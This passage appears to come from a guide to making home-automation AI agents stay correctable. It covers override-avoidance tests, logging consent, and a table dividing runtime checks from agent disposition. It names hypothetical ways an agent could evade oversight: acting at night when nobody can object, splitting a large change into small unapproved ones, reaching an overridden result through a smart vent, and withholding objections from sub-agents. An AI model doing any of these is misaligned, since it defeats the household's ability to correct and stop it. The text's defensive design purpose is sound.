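| Somebody at home can't use the controls | A person who can't respond | Ask whoever looks after them, or leave the setting alone |

A designer can check whether the agent is avoiding overrides by recalculating the schedule as if an override were equally likely at every hour, while still counting the discomfort. The agent will choose 03:00 again if it chose that hour because power is cheap, but will pick a different time if it chose 03:00 only because nobody was awake to object. Clark mentions a related technique, path-specific objectives, which leave unwanted routes of influence out of what the agent optimises.

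**The agent should not assume that a person it cannot reach consents.** Acting on silence can still be right, as the calculation above showed, but the agent is then relying on its own estimate or on permission that somebody gave earlier. A household might allow temperature changes of up to 2 °C for two hours without an answer, and require a "yes" for anything more. The log should record "approved", "seen, no objection" and "nobody reached" as different results. Only "approved" means that a person agreed, and "nobody reached" should never make the agent more confident next time.

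#### What to build into the runtime

Software outside the model can enforce part of each requirement, and the rest depends on the agent's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when no rule stops it.

| Requirement | What the runtime can enforce | What the disposition must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice and wait | Hold the command until the window closes | An honest and complete description of the change |
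| Keep people reachable | Send notices itself and check that they arrive | Reporting problems that the runtime doesn't monitor |
| Don't avoid people | Block night-time changes in occupied bedrooms without approval | Not looking for other unwatched moments |
| Don't treat silence as consent | Apply a fixed default to each type of action | Not splitting a large change into small ones that need no approval |
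| Respect an override | Reject new commands until the hold ends | Not getting the same result another way, such as closing a smart vent |
| Stay possible to stop | Keep the off-switch on a separate path and limit new sub-agents | Telling sub-agents about an objection |

The runtime should do as much of this as it can, because its rules don't depend on the model and also work for a simple scheduler, which has no meaningful disposition. But designers can write rules only for the forms of avoidance they think of. Hudson notes that penalising the one button is easy in a grid world, but that in more complicated settings an AI may notice channels that people have missed. The right-hand column therefore matters more as agents become more capable.

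Nobody can fully verify that column in advance. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A runtime could therefore grant permission one day at a time, after simulating a day in which some notices go unanswered and some overrides come from people without accounts. It could also compare how often somebody was reachable when the agent acted with how often somebody was at other times when the same change would have saved as much. If those figures are 20% and 60%, the agent should lose permission to act unattended until someone has found out why.
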